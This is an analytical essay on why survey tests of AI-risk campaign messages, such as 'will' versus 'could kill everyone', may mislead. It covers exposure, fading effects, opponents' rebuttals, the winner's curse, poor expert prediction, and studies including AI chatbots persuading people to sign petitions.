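Almost everybody in a survey experiment sees the message, because the researchers pay them to. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested presidential advertisements on American survey panelists in 2016 for *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Between 92% and 95% of the people assigned to watch an ad said afterward that they had seen a campaign ad. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviewed a decade of such experiments in one leading journal and found that the median participant spent 101 seconds with the message.

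Outside surveys, some messages reach far more people than others. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Suppose each view of ControlAI's videos came from a different person. A message that persuaded 4% of viewers would win over about 320 people from the 8,000 views on ControlAI's own YouTube channel. A message that persuaded only 2% would win over 32,000 from the 1.6 million views of the paid collaboration.

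Wording can also affect how many people watch. One of ControlAI's collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A survey that pays people to read both versions of a warning can't measure this. "Will kill everyone" might persuade a smaller share of readers than "could kill everyone" but more people in total, if more people click on it. Or it might make more people scroll past. A campaign could test this by randomly showing people one of two titles for the same video and counting the clicks.

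### Effects fade

Most message tests measure opinions within minutes of people seeing the message. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, questioned people several times and found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* surveyed people again six months after they received information about the climate. The only effect that was still statistically significant was on how likely people thought it was that temperatures would rise. The other estimates were still positive, so a small effect may have remained.

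Election campaigns provide some of the clearest examples of fading effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analyzed 40 existing field experiments and ran nine studies of their own. In a field experiment, a campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and leaves others alone. One television campaign initially raised support for its candidate by 5.4 points and one mailing gained 3.0 points, but neither had a detectable effect later.

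A group that needs public pressure during one legislative vote can advertise just before it. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants could take years to negotiate, so MIRI needs changes of opinion that last. The wording that is most persuasive five minutes after people see it may not be the most persuasive five months later, particularly if it works by frightening people and the fear wears off.

### Opponents reply

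Most message tests don't include an opposing message. Kalla and Broockman draw on experiments by Dennis Chong, James Druckman and others, in which one side's framing of an issue often stopped mattering once people had heard both sides. By then people have in mind everything they consider relevant, so emphasizing one point adds little.

*Competing with big business* tested messages about alcohol and sugary drink policies in the order they would appear in a real dispute. People first read either an advocacy message or a control text, and about two weeks later they read an industry message against the policies. Average support for the policies fell from 4.87 to 3.79, and it fell in every group. Because every group read the industry message, it is unclear how much of the drop that message caused. But people whose first message had forewarned them about the industry's arguments still supported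 the policies about 0.3 points more than the control group did.

Campaigners against advanced AI also face well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails lowers support about as much as evidence that it works raises it. An opponent could therefore argue against a pause without denying that AI is dangerous, by saying that the pause would fail because China would not join it.

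That reply works equally well against "will" and "could", but others work better against "will". An opponent can answer "will kill everyone" by quoting a respected researcher who puts the chance at 2%, whereas "could kill everyone" is consistent with that estimate. The wording that persuades more people in a test without rebuttals might therefore persuade fewer in a campaign where opponents reply. Researchers could check this by having half the participants in each group read a rebuttal before they answer.

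### How far real campaigns move votes

The largest collection of tests of political ads comes from Swayable, a company that runs survey experiments for campaigns. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed all 146 of its experiments on video ads for or against candidates in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The archive was complete, so campaigns could not leave out ads that tested poorly.

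This table compares those survey results with the effects of real contact, such as mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising.

| Source | What voters received | When researchers measured the effect | Average effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Ads for 2018 races, in a survey | Immediately | 2.3 |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Ads for 2020 races below the presidency, in a survey | Immediately | 1.2 |
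| Hewitt and colleagues | Ads for the 2020 presidential race, in a survey | Immediately | 0.8 |
| Coppock and colleagues | Ads for the 2016 presidential race, in a survey | Immediately | 0.7 |
| Kalla and Broockman | Real contact over two months before a general election | Soon after contact | 2.1 |
| Kalla and Broockman | Real contact over two months before a general election | Later | −0.6 |
| Kalla and Broockman | Real contact in the last two months before a general election | Close to the election | 0.1 |
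| Kalla and Broockman | Real contact about a ballot measure | Various times | 3.2 |

The estimates for early contact and the 0.7 for 2016 are imprecise, and the true effect could be zero in any of the three cases. The estimate for late contact is more precise. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that late contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading of the evidence is one in 175.

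They think party labels explain why ballot measures are different. In a general election, voters know which candidate belongs to their party and have already learned as much about the candidates as they want to. A ballot measure has no party label, so a leaflet can still change how they vote.

AI policy resembles a ballot measure as long as voters don't identify the issue with either party, and a campaign for a pause then has some chance of persuading both liberals and conservatives. If one party adopts the pause and the other opposes it, AI policy becomes more like a general election, and voters can take their party's position without considering whether AI will, could or won't kill them. YouGov's polls already show concern about extinction rising among liberals but not conservatives.

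These figures may understate the effect a warning about AI can have, since many people know far less about superintelligence than about a presidential candidate. However, people who know little about a subject can still ignore an ad about it.

### Why the best of ten messages looks better than it is

Campaigns usually test several messages and use the one that scores highest. That score is partly luck, and the more messages they test, the more luck is likely to have raised it.

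Suppose a campaign tests ten warnings on 1,000 people each and compares the results with a control group, in which half the people support a pause. Each warning really adds 2 points. Chance typically moves a group of that size about 1.6 points up or down (its standard error), and the luckiest of ten groups will, on average, land 1.54 standard errors above its true value. The winning warning will therefore seem to add

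2 + 1.54 × 1.6 = 4.4 points (after rounding),

more than double its real effect.

If the warnings' true effects instead differ, with a standard deviation of 1 point around the average of 2, they vary about as much, relative to that average, as Hewitt and colleagues found among campaign ads. The share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is then the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance, or 1 / (1 + 2.5), which is 29%.

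| | All ten warnings equally good | The warnings really differ |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| How much the winner seems to add | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| How much the winner really adds | 2.0 | 2.8 |

In the second case, the test helped the campaign find a warning that beats the average by 0.8 points. But a campaigner who expects 4.9 points will be disappointed, and might wrongly conclude that the public has turned against the message.

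Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several short messages beat a control message in preliminary tests, according to *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*. The researchers tested four of them in further studies, and none consistently beat a standard public health message. One that had seemed to work failed about two weeks later in a nearly identical study. The first result may have been due to chance, or Americans may have made up their minds about the pandemic in the meantime.

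Among the tests of AI messages, luck probably matters most in the AI Impacts polls, which used small groups, and much less in the Seismic Foundation's ranking. Researchers can correct for luck by testing the winning message again on new people and using only the second result to estimate its effect.

Published research can mislead in a similar way if journals print only significant results. Coppock and colleagues ran 59 experiments and found small, similar effects throughout. If they had published only the significant results on how favorably people viewed the candidates, readers would have seen one ad with a large intended effect and three that backfired. Researchers could easily have come up with a theory to explain the difference.

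### Experts are poor at guessing

Campaigners who don't trust small tests have little reason to rely on experience instead. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 real messages on 21 political issues, using more than 23,000 participants. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict which messages had worked. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the practitioners did barely better than chance and not meaningfully better than the public, although 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Experience did not improve their predictions.

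In the study *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners predicted more accurately than laypeople, but every group expected larger effects than the messages had.

Campaigners disagree about how people respond to warnings. Soares expects courage to win people over, while Amodei thinks sensational warnings made a backlash inevitable. Their knowledge of AI is little reason to trust either judgment, since the practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study knew a lot about politics and still predicted poorly which messages would persuade the public.

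General rules about style are not much more reliable. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate the ads on features such as tone, emotion, use of facts and choice of speaker. These features had 39 chances to predict success consistently across different kinds of election, and did so only once. In 2020, "pushier" ads, which told viewers more aggressively and explicitly what to do or think, improved candidates' favorability more but did not consistently win more votes.

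Pushiness is the closest thing in the archive to the bluntness MIRI recommends, so the result is mildly encouraging for MIRI. But the assistants often disagreed about how pushy an ad was, and nobody randomly assigned pushiness. Rules that held in one election also often failed in the next, so the results of even a good 2023 test of "will" against "could" might not apply after the events of 2026.

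### Changing opinions and collecting signatures

A campaign also needs action from some of the people it persuades. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured both opinions and actions. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. The control group talked about a neutral subject, such as recycling. In the other groups, the model tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they opened a petition page and entered their name and email address.

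The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where the AI models used eight strategies, all of which worked.

| Strategy | Increase in signing, in points |
|---|---|
| A free choice among all the others | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading people through a series of small commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

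Giving facts ranked last of the eight strategies for getting signatures, although it was among the best at changing opinions. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.18. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, the correlation was 0.05. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

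Opinions and actions could still be related. With so few conditions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. Hewitt and colleagues cite two earlier reviews as reassurance that surveys usually identify the messages that change real behavior, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite the same reviews as evidence that surveys don't always do so. Nobody can yet say how well a question about opinions would substitute for counting signatures, so campaigners who want signatures should count them directly.

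The 19.7 points don't carry over to a warning about AI extinction. Unlike a billboard, a chatbot can answer each person's objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to stay in the conversation. None of the petitions was about superintelligence, though one in the first experiment was about nuclear war.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. An AI campaign looking for volunteers should therefore find out how people who are already worried respond to each wording, even if skeptics dislike the one that works. The petition total from Social Change Lab's trial doesn't show this, because it doesn't separate new converts from existing supporters.

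Certainty may have more effect on beliefs than on actions. Saying that a catastrophe "will" or "could" happen is a claim about the issue, like the facts that did worst at producing signatures, and gives listeners no specific action to take. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* offers similar evidence from an experiment in which 935 climate skeptics read newspaper articles. Reading about climate change strengthened their belief that the problem was urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, but the effect was only 0.07 on an index that also covered policy support, action and a donation.

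### What campaigns about AI have achieved

ControlAI has had the most success with lawmakers. It says that in little more than a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction from superintelligence, and that 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on the subject. These results are good evidence that many politicians will listen to talk of extinction, although policy experts had warned that they would not.

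It is harder to judge how much the support matters. By one critic's count, only 35 of the 112 supporters sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members and far more power than the Lords. Signing a statement is also much less politically risky than voting for a law that powerful companies oppose. ControlAI finds politicians by cold email, and those who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who don't reply.

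None of this is evidence that "will" works better than "could". ControlAI is blunt about its subject, but the document it has shared most with lawmakers is the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which refers only to a "risk" of extinction. ControlAI did not randomly select some lawmakers to receive a more certain version. It could send each wording to half of the House of Commons and compare how many members agreed to a meeting, but with 325 members per group, the test would reliably detect only a large difference, such as a rise from 10% to 17.5%.

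A volunteer who canvassed in a New York congressional primary in 2026 also found people receptive. About 90% of the voters who stopped to chat stayed for the whole conversation about AI, and the volunteer judged that four to eight conversations an hour were persuasive. But canvassers can't easily judge their own persuasiveness, and there was no comparison group. Kalla and Broockman found that conversations with trained canvassers usually changed no votes late in a general election. Votes may be easier to change in a primary, where the candidates share a party.

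The canvasser mostly used hedged phrases, such as "we could lose control over it". A skeptic pointed out that voters might take this to mean that companies and governments, rather than ordinary people, will control AI. If so, the voters who agreed with the canvasser had a different danger in mind.

The warnings by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in September 2026 spread much further, and Hubinger's estimate alarmed people even though it implied an almost 90% chance of survival. A warning evidently doesn't have to sound certain to attract attention. Axios notes that influential figures in AI had been giving similar odds for years. They had caused no comparable panic, so the number alone cannot explain the reaction. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's position at Anthropic and the company's coming stock-market launch may all have added to it, and AI had become much more capable over the previous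 year.

The political effects are just as hard to trace. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers, but Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, seven months before Coxon resigned. Americans were also already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers. The polls taken that autumn have no comparison group of Americans who missed the news.

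The November 2026 midterm elections are also a poor test of wording. Voters respond to a candidate's party, record and positions on other issues as well as to warnings about AI. Campaigns did not randomly assign districts to hear that AI "will" or "could" kill everyone, so even if candidates who used one wording had won more often, they might have been running in easier districts.

### What a short test misses

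People in a message test usually see the warning once, whereas a real campaign repeats it, which might strengthen the effect or annoy people. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. With repetition, people favorably disposed toward scientific authority found the messages easier to read and became more likely to support action on climate change, while those unfavorably disposed found them more tiring and became less likely to support it.

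A single test of "will kill everyone" could miss a similar split. Yet *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, a preregistered study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that seeing a message twice instead of once made no significant difference. Baum and colleagues calculate that measuring how the effects of partisan news build up over several exposures would take unrealistically many respondents.

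Credibility can also change over years, especially if a forecast appears to fail. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that AI safety's strongest assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI anyway and will leave out concerns that have no organized constituency. A survey question about whether a professor seems trustworthy can't show which of them is right, because both are predicting the results of years of campaigning.

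Warnings may also affect how politicians treat AI safety as a whole. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarized the field, with policymakers either embracing AI safety or pushing back against it. A message that gains 4 points among the public could still be a bad choice if it makes half of Congress think of AI safety as the other party's cause. To detect this effect, researchers would need to test messages on legislators and their staff, who are few and busy and may answer surveys cautiously.

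Surveys also can't detect very rare reactions. If a wording provoked violence in one listener in ten million, a survey of 12,000 people would almost certainly miss it. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man arrested had reportedly written about existential risk from AI, and an OpenAI executive blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers". Transformer argues that if dire warnings reliably radicalized people, decades of them about the climate would have led to more violence.

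### Why testing is still worthwhile

Testing costs little compared with advertising. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that chose their ads by experiment. In the simulations, testing gained about 1,600 votes for a campaign with $1 million for advertising and about 15,000 for one with $5 million. Spending roughly 10% to 13% of the budget on tests worked best. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that an ad twice as effective as another in a survey would also be twice as effective on television, but they know of no one who has checked this.

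AI campaigners could afford a good test. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that testing ads costs $2.50 per respondent. At that price, the experiment on certainty, which needs 12,300 people, would cost about $31,000, not counting any follow-up survey. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, plans to spend $100,000 a month funding videos about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Tests are better at rejecting bad messages than at choosing between good ones. If a warning lowers support for a pause by 4 points, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group will show a loss about 96% of the time. If two warnings both work and one is better by half a point, the better one will score higher in the same experiment only about 59% of the time. A campaigner who fears that "will kill everyone" drives listeners away can therefore check cheaply for a large immediate backlash, though a small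 advantage over "could" may be too expensive to detect.
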